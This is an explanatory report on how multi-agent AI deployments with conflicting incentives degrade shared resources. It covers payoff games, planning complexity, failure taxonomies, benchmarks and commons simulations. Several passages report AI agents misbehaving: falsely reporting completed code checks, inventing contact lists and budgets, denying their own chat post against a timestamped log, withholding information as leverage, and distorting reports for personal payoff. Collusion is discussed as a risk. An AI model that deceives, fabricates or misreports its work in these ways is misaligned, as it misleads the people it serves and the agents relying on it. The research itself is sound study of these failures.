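# Keeping multi-agent AI deployments healthy when the agents have conflicting incentives

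## Agents, their principals and what a healthy system is

In a multi-agent AI deployment, several AI agents operate at once and affect one another. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A company that runs every agent can redesign the whole system when something goes wrong. Increasingly, though, agents act for different principals while using the same websites, markets and computing capacity. These agents have conflicting incentives, meaning that what is best for one agent or its principal is not best for the others, though all may still gain from cooperating.

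Each agent can then serve its own user well while the agents together degrade the shared resources they depend on. Engineers and economists have remedies for such problems, including rate limits, prices, norms, contracts and automatic brakes. But no known design reliably prevents the damage when some participants stand to gain by evading the safeguards.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent from a single prompt to a model by its cycle of planning, acting and observing. This cycle also creates load on other people's systems. An agent looking for a cheap flight plans a search, queries an airline's server, reads the fares, tries other dates and queries again. It may repeat this hundreds of times, where a person would tire after a few rounds, and every round adds traffic to a server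 that someone else runs.

Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system broadly, as any system in which two or more agents can affect what each other does or knows. Two agents form such a system if they exchange messages or edit the same folder, even if nobody planned the connection. In mid-2026, the companies the researchers consulted often had several agents but rarely linked them on purpose. The agents were more likely to interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Consumers' own agents had also begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer-facing services.

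### How widely people and companies use agents

The clearest numbers on personal agents are for Muse, which Meta announced on 8 September 2026 in *Introducing Muse*. Muse can order groceries online or call customer service for its user, as ABC News reported in *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, some weeks after the launch, over 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week and over 4 million used it in some way each week. The account and weekly counts may come from different dates, so they can't reliably show what share of account holders use Muse each week.

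Estimates of how many companies use agents depend on who is surveyed. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy McKinsey, draws on a survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These respondents are not typical of business at large, since nearly nine in ten reported regular use of some kind of AI. The nationally representative survey behind the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that only 17% to 20% of US businesses used any AI between December 2025 and May 2026. So agents are common in large companies and still unusual in the ordinary firm, though millions of them now act for people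 who have never met.

### One API, many assistants

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or work from another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical API shared by many AI assistants, each acting for a different user. Each assistant can call the API heavily to get the most for its own user, or hold back so that the service stays available. If too many call it heavily, the API throttles requests and everyone waits longer. The assistants do not know one another and have no way to agree on fair use. They also make decisions too quickly for users to approve each one, so users give general instructions and leave the individual decisions to the assistants.

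The example is hard because the sensible choice for each assistant is bad for the group, not because the API is difficult to operate. Suppose that 100 assistants share the API, and that an assistant that calls heavily saves its own user ten seconds but delays each of the other 99 users by half a second. That delay is an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision. The delays add up to 49.5 seconds, so the group loses 39.5 seconds overall even though the assistant's own user gains ten. If all 100 assistants call heavily, every user saves ten seconds and loses 49.5. No assistant can fix this alone, because going back to light calling would slow its own user by another ten seconds, and the other 99 assistants would still delay that user.

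The same behaviour can be harmless in a smaller group. With 15 assistants and the same numbers, if every assistant calls heavily, each user saves ten seconds and loses seven. The break-even point is 21 assistants. Beyond that, each new assistant makes the service worse, even though none of the existing ones has changed what it does.

### The prisoner's dilemma and equilibrium

The smallest version of the problem is the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating means holding back, and defecting means calling heavily. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's, and higher is better.

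| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each. A game with this structure, for two players or two thousand, is a social dilemma: each player gains by defecting whatever the others do or expect, yet all are worse off if everyone defects. (Many writers use the term more loosely, for any situation in which selfish incentives and the common good come apart.)

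An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this table. If both players cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one defects, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and this one has the lowest total payoff in the table.

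Appeals and agreements are therefore weak remedies by themselves. Even if both players promise to hold back, each still gains by breaking the promise. A remedy has to change the payoffs, or what the players can know and do. In this table, a fine of more than 1 for every defection would be enough, because each player would then do better by cooperating, whatever the other chose. Somebody would still have to detect the defection and collect the fine.

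Repeating the game can also help, because a player can punish defection by defecting in return. This works with two players because each knows what the other did. In the games that Willis and colleagues use to model the shared API, a player sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round. It cannot single out a defector, and retaliating by defecting also harms the cooperators.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

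Not every failure among agents is a social dilemma. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone would want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective. For example, drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but not if some do each. Agents have the same objective only if they rank the outcomes the same way. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have different objectives, because each prefers the outcome in which it wins. The same is true of the assistants at the shared API, since each wants fast service for its own user.

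Conflict is a failure among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the term for any outcome in such a setting, hostile or not, in which at least one party could be better off without making another worse off. This includes overfishing as well as war. In one of their examples, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The user gets a small convenience, but other diners find the restaurants full.

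Collusion generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, as when firms that should compete agree to keep prices high. If the operator of the shared API sold its capacity by auction, assistants that all agreed to bid low would be colluding against the operator. Measures that help agents cooperate can therefore also help them collude. For example, assistants could use the same communication channel to agree to limit their requests or to agree on low bids.

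Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable, because in those cases the agents' objectives diverge from the outcome people want. Making each agent more faithful to its principal does not solve this either, because agents that faithfully serve people with opposed interests will have opposed objectives.

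In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy, that most of the dynamics the report covers were still in the future. A year later, Willis and colleagues noted that traffic from AI crawlers, programs that download training data, had already knocked small code-hosting websites offline.

### Measuring system health

System health is how well the whole deployment works over time. In a healthy system, the shared resource lasts, service stays available, total benefit is high, no participant is starved, and the system recovers from shocks. A system can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others, so a single number can't adequately measure its health.

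Where there is a stock of something, such as a reserve of computing credits or fish in a lake, the obvious thing to watch is its level. A service like the API has no stock, so the natural measures are availability (the share of requests that get an answer) and delay. Delay can rise very suddenly as load nears capacity. In the simplest textbook queue, with requests arriving at random and a server that handles 100 a second on average, the mean time to an answer is 0.02 seconds at a load of 50 requests a second, 0.1 seconds at 90, and a full second at 99. An operator might overlook the rise in load from 90 to 99, even though it makes users wait ten times as long.

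Total benefit needs a scale before anyone can compare one system with another. Willis and colleagues use welfare efficiency, which sets the worst achievable total at 0 and the best at 1:

welfare efficiency = (actual total − worst total) ÷ (best total − worst total)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the totals range from 2 to 4, so mutual defection scores 0, mutual cooperation scores 1, and defection by only one player scores 0.5. In a real deployment, an operator would have to estimate the best and worst totals.

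A system can also have perfect welfare efficiency while destroying the resource it depends on. In one game from the same study, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, for 20 rounds. They earn the highest possible total by holding back for the first 19 rounds and harvesting everything in the last, which gives a welfare efficiency of 1 but leaves no forest. The score covers only those 20 rounds, which is a good reason to track the resource separately.

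The total also doesn't show who gets what. Suppose the 100 assistants at the API could together complete 1,000 tasks an hour at best and none at worst.

| | Tasks per assistant | Total | Welfare efficiency | Worst-off assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even service | 9 for all 100 | 900 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Uneven service | 10 for 95, none for 5 | 950 | 0.95 | 0 |

Uneven service scores higher, even though five users get nothing. The median would not reveal this, since it rises from 9 to 10. Average delay may not either, if the operator computes it over answered requests, because the five starved assistants have no answered requests. An operator needs to measure the spread between participants, and the simplest measures are the result for the worst-off and the share who fall below a set minimum. Some spread is legitimate (a principal may have paid for more capacity), but leaving a participant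 with nothing is hard to defend. The definition of conflict also misses some uneven outcomes. In the payoff table, the outcome in which one player gets 3 and the other 0 does not count as conflict, since nobody can help the victim without taking something from the defector.

Recovery time is how long the system takes to return to normal after a shock. In the forest game, if half the stock is gone and every player then shows restraint, the game's growth rule brings the forest back above 90% of capacity in four rounds. From a quarter of capacity it takes seven rounds, and from zero the forest never recovers. Two deployments with equally good averages can differ greatly in how close they come to a collapse they can't recover from.

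### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on an API that nobody else is using. Calling the API heavily gets answers sooner and delays no one, so an assistant that does this scores better. If a hundred developers run this test honestly and release assistants that pass it, the assistants' heavy calling on a shared API can leave every user 39.5 seconds worse off.

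Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Reid and colleagues argue for governing the system of agents as a whole, because some failures inherently "do not decompose across individual agents". Willis and colleagues conclude that a model can rank highly on standard benchmarks and still undermine cooperation when many copies interact. In their simulations, large groups drifted towards selfish strategies and low welfare.

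Developers could test whole populations of agents, and simulations of this kind are a start, but a developer does not know which other agents will share the service, how many there will be, or what their users will have told them to do. Willis and colleagues gave their players two possible actions and fixed their strategies in advance, and they present the results as signs of risk, not as predictions about any particular deployment. Even a perfect forecast would not change the incentive. If a developer learned that heavy calling would ruin the service, it could make its own assistant hold back, but its users would then be like the lone cooperator in the payoff table, who gets 0 while the other player gets 3.

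## Why agents with a common goal already fail to coordinate

The lone cooperator in the payoff table loses because the other player gains by defecting. But even when every agent has the same goal and none gains by defecting, groups of agents often do worse than one agent working alone. The agents see different things, so each must guess what the others know and will do next.

Messages help agents coordinate, but the number of pairs that might need to talk grows much faster than the group. A group of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten agents have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. Sending everything through one coordinator avoids most of these exchanges, but the coordinator then has to read every message, and the other agents never see what it leaves out of its summaries.

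### Planning for two agents with partial views

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved how hard it can be to plan for agents that share a goal but receive separate observations. In their model, two agents share one reward. At every step, each agent receives its own observation and picks an action, and the two actions together affect what happens next. The agents may agree beforehand on a plan that lists what each will do after every possible sequence of its own observations. The problem is to decide whether any such plan earns at least a given reward on average.

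| Who decides | What they see | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | Everything | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One controller | Part of the situation | PSPACE-complete: needs only polynomial memory, but probably more than polynomial time |
| Two or more agents | Each a different part | NEXP-complete: provably not solvable in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means the work grows as some fixed power of the problem's size, the usual standard for a manageable problem. NEXP contains problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, and a NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any of them. The impossibility in the last row holds whether or not P equals NP.

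With two possible observations, two possible actions and five steps, an agent can face 31 different histories. That allows 2³¹ plans for one agent, about 2.1 billion, and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans for two. A single controller can avoid searching every plan by starting from the last step and working out the best action after each history separately. Two agents can't do this, because A's best action depends on what B will do, and B will act on observations that A doesn't know. Changing A's action after one history can change the best actions throughout B's plan.

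Bernstein and colleagues built their proof on a tiling puzzle. Two agents must cover an enormous floor so that neighbouring tiles match. Each agent learns one location and names a tile for it, without knowing which location the other has. They avoid a penalty only if their answers fit a single legal tiling, so they have to agree on a tiling for the whole floor in advance. The result holds even when the agents' observations would together reveal the full state, which neither agent can see alone.

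This is a worst-case result about perfect plans, and real teams can settle for good ones. Free, instant and complete communication would also let the two agents act as one controller. Without it, planning quickly gets harder. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm for agents that share what they know every K steps, and its search space grows doubly exponentially with K. Separating the agents' work helps much more. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem drops to NP-complete, which can still be hard but far less so, when neither agent's actions affect the other's part of the world or what the other sees, and the two together still see everything. Giving the agents a clearly defined goal does not make the problem easier in this way by itself.

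### The AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project by the research initiative AI Digest, in which agents pursue shared goals using their own computers, a group chat and common documents. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is Kozobarich's account of following the project as an outside observer while it grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight. Because the project is not a controlled experiment and its models and goals keep changing, it can show what goes wrong but not how often or exactly why.

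Memory is one weak point. After 40 actions an agent must decide what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long it must summarise it. Some facts drop out, so the agent repeats work. It is more awkward when the notes leave out the agent's doubts. An agent that only partly checked a document may later read in its own notes that it checked thoroughly, and other agents then build on that claim.

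The agents also have no reliable signal that work is finished. In one discussion of what they might ask humans to do in the physical world, an agent suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors, civic infrastructure surveys and activities across 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the last one, and the agents praised one another's ideas. According to AI Digest's timeline, a machine-written summary that may contain errors, they then lost two days because only one of them could open the link to a form. At other times agents stopped too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early, and the project eventually added automatic reminders for idle agents.

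A third problem is false consensus, in which agents treat their agreement as evidence. During a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 posted in the group chat that it was the saboteur. When another agent noticed, Sonnet denied posting it. A third agent produced the timestamped log, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the agent that first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in the log, even though it was correct.

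That game gave the saboteur a reason to deceive, so it isn't a pure case of agents with a common goal. A better example is an event the agents organised together. According to the project's own review of 2025, quoted in Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people, every other agent came to believe it was real, and the group wasted more than eight hours. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* reports that o3 also made up a budget and a phone, and that other agents tend to save such claims to memory as facts. The event still took place.

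Experiments have reproduced this kind of false agreement. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept the agents' roles and prompts fixed and varied how they interacted. In repeated group discussions, the majority's view prevailed even when the moderator initially opposed it. When the researchers marked one agent as an authority, others dropped plans that met the required standards to follow it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar forecasting case in which peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view.

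How often agents reach a false consensus is unclear. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts the failures in 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels, and sycophancy is among the rarest. False consensus may be memorable but uncommon on ordinary tasks.

### Where shared work breaks down

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 step-by-step records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. They studied 150 of these closely to develop MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups. System design problems, such as an agent repeating steps or losing the conversation history, account for 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, which here means working at cross purposes, accounts for 32.3%. The other 23.5% are verification failures, where nobody checks the output properly. Most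 of the failures in these frameworks therefore fall outside the exchanges between agents, though the shares may not hold for deployments in general.

MAST doesn't show whether one agent would have done better. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests this with 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents each add a different feature to the same codebase. They work on separate copies and can send each other messages. The researchers then merge the copies, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. The features are always compatible, but building them usually means changing overlapping code.

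Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller trial of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Both models date from 2025 and coding agents have improved quickly, so the 25% figure is out of date. The gap between one agent and two is more useful, though its size may change too.

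The agents did use the message channel, for as much as 20% of their steps. Messages reduced conflicts between edits but made no significant difference to success. In one failure the agents agreed on who would edit which lines and never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find the underlying causes:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
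- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, as when a direct question got no answer.

In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain the check. The other agent couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code, so it had to rely on the report.

Agents in successful pairs made promises their partner could rely on without checking, such as the exact line ranges they would edit, and both agents confirmed how the work was split. Pairs that opened with a plan had edit conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. This is a correlation, but it held in seven of eight difficulty bands.

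### When helping costs nothing

CooperBench requires agents to cooperate while writing difficult code. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes nearly all of the difficulty. Ten copies of one model play 20 rounds with 100 pieces of information scattered among them. Each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each, and a public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send information for free, and the sender keeps its own copy. Every agent is instructed to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

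The best policy is to ask for everything missing, send whatever others ask for and submit finished tasks at once. Each pair of tasks then takes two rounds, so ten agents complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A scripted player following this policy averaged 204. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, and o3-mini reached 50%. o3 reached only 17%, although it is a stronger model than o3-mini. Across the eight models, general capability did not predict the result, though eight is too few to rule out a moderate link.

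To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Its private reasoning fits this result. 39% of o3's recorded thoughts explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. In one of them, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game gave it nothing to bargain for.

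Withholding may not fully explain the failure. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and reached 50% of the maximum. With automated requests, it reached only 17% of the maximum, and simple unwillingness to share would not explain the drop. Perhaps receiving too many requests also causes problems.

Small changes helped a lot. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about 49% of the maximum. Spelling out the best policy roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output, to about 77%. Yadav and colleagues propose bonuses for models that withhold information and instructions for models that execute badly, but the results only partly fit this, since GPT-5-mini withheld information and still gained more from instructions than from the bonus. Hiding the other agents' results helped several models but cut Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

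### Tasks on which teams do better

Some teams beat single agents by a wide margin. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. Tools, prompts and computing budget were held equal, so a team could not win just by using more computing power. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

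| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

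Financial analysis splits well among agents because one can study regulation and news, another company filings and a third operations, while a coordinator combines the findings. A single agent had to do these searches in sequence and covered less ground. Crafting a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three steps in a fixed order. Teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which is instantaneous, and another to check an inventory that every agent could see. Their messages used up a budget that a single agent spent on the task. Both results fit the theory, in which planning gets easier when agents' parts of the work don't affect one another.

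Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and the overhead remains. This is only a tendency, since the best team on office tasks outperformed a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. Their statistical model accounts for only 37% of the variation in performance on held-out configurations, but it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of them. Across all their results, teams lowered performance by an average of 0.3%, though this average is a poor guide to any particular task. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews other work in which gains level off or reverse as teams grow, with similar explanations: duplicated output, too little diversity and rising coordination overhead.

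Searching for security flaws is another task that divides well, since one agent's discovery rarely interferes with another's. Anthropic compared a coordinating swarm with independent agents that each had an assigned place to look. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Coordination widened coverage without clearly lowering the cost. About half of the swarm's finds lay outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, and inside those directories the two methods cost about the same per flaw. The swarm's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

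### What conflicting incentives add

Apart from the saboteurs in the Village's game, none of these agents had anything to gain by lying. When incentives conflict, an agent may gain by misreporting what only it knows. Huang and colleagues tested a pipeline in which one agent held information that the later agents needed, and found that such an agent may omit, distort or invent details to raise its own payoff. The later agents then act on a false report, while the coordination appears to have worked. Warnings and appeals to fairness were often not enough to prevent this when exploiting others still raised the agent's payoff.

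Planning doesn't get easier when agents compete, either. *Competition Adds Complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) shows that deciding whether one of two opposed teams has a strategy with a positive expected reward is complete for NEXP with an oracle for NP. This means it is among the hardest problems that a NEXP machine could solve if given instant answers to NP questions. The problem is at least as hard as its cooperative version and probably harder.

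Separate principals also change what counts as a failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures between agents of different principals with those in MAST. Some MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, disappear when each agent keeps its own. Other failures arise only between agents of different principals, and an act that faithfully serves one principal can be a failure for another.

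An honest mistake then becomes hard to tell from defection. If the agent that promised the check at lines 100–104 had worked for a rival company, its partner would have seen the same confident report and the same missing code. Short-sightedness can also look like greed. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that agents sharing a scarce energy reserve drew it down so far that they damaged their own later supply, although self-interested agents that gave enough weight to the future would have preserved the reserve.

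Yadav and colleagues could distinguish unwillingness from inability because they controlled every agent and could automate half of the exchange. Reid and colleagues point out that no one has that control once several organisations deploy their own agents. Someone who sees only the broken promises can easily punish the wrong agents. Suppose 95 honest agents and five defectors make ten promises each. If the honest agents break one in ten by accident and the defectors break half on purpose, 95 of the 120 broken promises come from honest agents.

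## How self-interested agents exhaust a shared resource

Economists' explanation of how users exhaust a shared resource starts with open access, where nobody owns or regulates the resource and each user draws on it whenever doing so is profitable. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount, H. Scott Gordon showed in a 1954 model of a fishery that competition under open access destroys the surplus the fishery could have yielded. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" made the problem famous with the example of a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so every herder keeps adding animals. By 1993 R. M. Turner had applied the argument to AI systems that share a limited resource.

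In both accounts, sensible individual choices ruin the resource. In later models, which follow a regrowing resource over time, users who care enough about their own future harvests may preserve it without any rule, while sufficiently impatient users deplete it. So agents that exhaust a resource may be responding correctly to a bad incentive, or they may be harming themselves through short-sightedness. These two problems can produce the same outcome but need different remedies.

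### A forest with two ways of harvesting

The forest game of Willis and colleagues is simple enough to work through by hand. A group of n agents shares a stock S, which can't exceed a capacity k. In each round, a restrained agent takes S/2n and a greedy agent takes S/n, which is twice as much. If S′ is what remains after the harvest, the stock regrows to

S′ × (3 − 2S′/k)

or to k, whichever is smaller. A nearly empty forest almost triples in a round, while a half-full one doubles.

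Willis and colleagues set k, the size of a full forest, to 4n, where n is the number of agents. If everyone holds back, the group takes half of a full forest each round, and the remaining half doubles to refill it. Each agent gets 2n/n = 2 per round for as long as the game lasts. If everyone is greedy, each agent gets 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because no forest remains to regrow.

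### What one greedy agent gains

The following calculations start from these rules but do not appear in the study. Suppose that one agent is always greedy and the other n − 1 always hold back. After each harvest, a fraction a = (n − 1)/2n of the stock remains. The stock settles at the level where regrowth exactly replaces the harvest:

a × (3 − 2aS/k) = 1

Solving for S gives S = k × n(n − 3)/(n − 1)². Each round, the greedy agent takes S/n, which is 4n(n − 3)/(n − 1)².

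| Group size | Greedy agent, per round | Each restrained agent | Whole group | Whole group if all hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 16 | 3.70 | 1.85 | 31.4 | 32 |
| 64 | 3.93 | 1.97 | 127.9 | 128 |

In a group of four, the greedy agent eventually gets 1.78, less than the 2 it would get by holding back. In a group of 64, the greedy agent nearly doubles its income permanently. Each of the others loses about 0.03 per round, which they would hardly notice.

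Even in the group of four, greed leaves an agent worse off only after about 50 rounds. Starting from a full forest, the greedy agent earns more than 2 in each of the first 12 rounds, and over 20 rounds it collects about 46, compared with 40 for holding back. A selfish agent would therefore be greedy if it planned 20 rounds ahead, but not if it planned 100 rounds ahead. In the group of 64, restraint is never the better choice, however far ahead the agent plans.

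All 64 agents face the same temptation, however, and the forest can't support many greedy ones. If a third of the agents are greedy, each harvest leaves only a third of the stock, and even a threefold regrowth can't build it back up, so the forest dwindles to nothing.

| Greedy agents out of 64 | Each greedy agent, per round | Each restrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 1.97 |
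| 8 | 3.27 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 22 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that each agent permanently chooses either restraint or greed and cares only about its long-run income. An agent can then earn more by switching to greed until 20 agents have switched. At that point no agent can gain by changing alone, so the group is in equilibrium, earning about 17% of what it would under full restraint. The group would end up there even if every agent understood the forest perfectly, because the failure comes entirely from their incentives.

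Small groups have some protection. In a group of four, an agent gains from greed only if no other agent is greedy. If a second agent also turns greedy, the two collect only about 12.5 each over 20 rounds.

### When users copy whatever earns more

Fixed behaviour is a crude assumption, since a real agent can respond to what the others do. Willis and colleagues therefore asked three small language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write the strategies. They gave each model the rules of a game and told it to be either collective or selfish, with four synonyms for each attitude. The model described a strategy in plain English and then translated it into Python code. The researchers collected 512 strategies for every combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total. Coded strategies can play in large groups without further calls to the model, and a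 developer can read them before releasing them.

The forest was one of three games. In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the contributions double before everyone shares them equally. A contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of four but only 1/32 of it in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. Each player that doesn't contribute ends up with 1 more than each player that does.

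The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After every four games, each user looked at one randomly chosen other user and either copied that user's model and attitude or kept its own. The chance of copying was 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is how much more the other user earned, on a scale from −1 to 1. Equal earnings gave a 50% chance, and even the largest possible advantage raised it only to 73%. The table shows where the population had settled after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, with welfare efficiency as a percentage.

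| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool (forest) | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% for collective risk is no milder a failure than the other two results. The worst outcome in that game occurs when 31 of 64 players contribute and just miss the threshold, so their contributions are wasted. If nobody ever contributed, the group would avoid that waste and score 24%.

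Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them, by chance, contain only collective agents. Those groups earn a lot, and other users copy them. A group of 64 is almost always mixed, so its selfish members profit from the others' restraint. Letting users play 16 games between comparisons instead of four barely changed the results. Changing how strongly users favour higher earners affected which strategies spread, but large groups still carried the greater risk.

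Much of the 91% in the small forest groups is due to one model. By the end, 84% of users in these groups had chosen Gemini, about half of them with selfish instructions, because even its selfish strategies preserve the forest in a group of four. But in groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only 50% welfare efficiency even when every agent had collective instructions, while Claude's and GPT's collective strategies still did well. A developer who tested only groups of four could easily pick the wrong model for a large deployment.

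The wording of the instruction also mattered. In the forest game, strategies written for the word "collective" behaved more like the selfish strategies than like those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial" with all three models. Users who ask an assistant to consider the group may not get the restraint they expect.

### Draining an energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked for the point where overuse begins. In their simulation, four copies of one model each manage electricity for a small producer that also consumes power. Each producer has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Its own battery therefore leaves it 2.75 kWh short, so the four together need 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve. An agent can draw on the reserve, contribute to it, switch off up to 3 kWh of its own flexible demand, or fall back on expensive grid power.

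The reserve holds 60 kWh and renews fastest when half full. The researchers varied only the renewal speed, so that peak renewal was sometimes above the 11 kWh of demand and sometimes below it. They also ran a check with faster renewal and higher demand. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many rounds there would be. The researchers instructed them to keep their own supply going and warned them that draining the reserve would lower its future capacity "for everyone, including you".

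The first three model columns below show the reserve gap, which is the reserve's average shortfall over 24 rounds from the level at which it renews fastest. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below that level.

| Peak renewal / demand (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Impatient selfish benchmark | Patient selfish benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
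| 13.75 / 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 / 11 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 / 11 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 9.17 / 11 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |
| 13.5 / 16.2 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0 |

All three models overdrew the reserve when renewal could not cover demand, but left it healthy otherwise. At a peak renewal of 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 runs ended a night with the reserve practically empty. The agents then had to buy the grid power they had been trying to avoid, and at least 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

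The agents could have prevented this with a small cut in use. Demand exceeded renewal by 1.83 kWh a night, so switching off half a kWh of flexible demand per agent would have been roughly enough.

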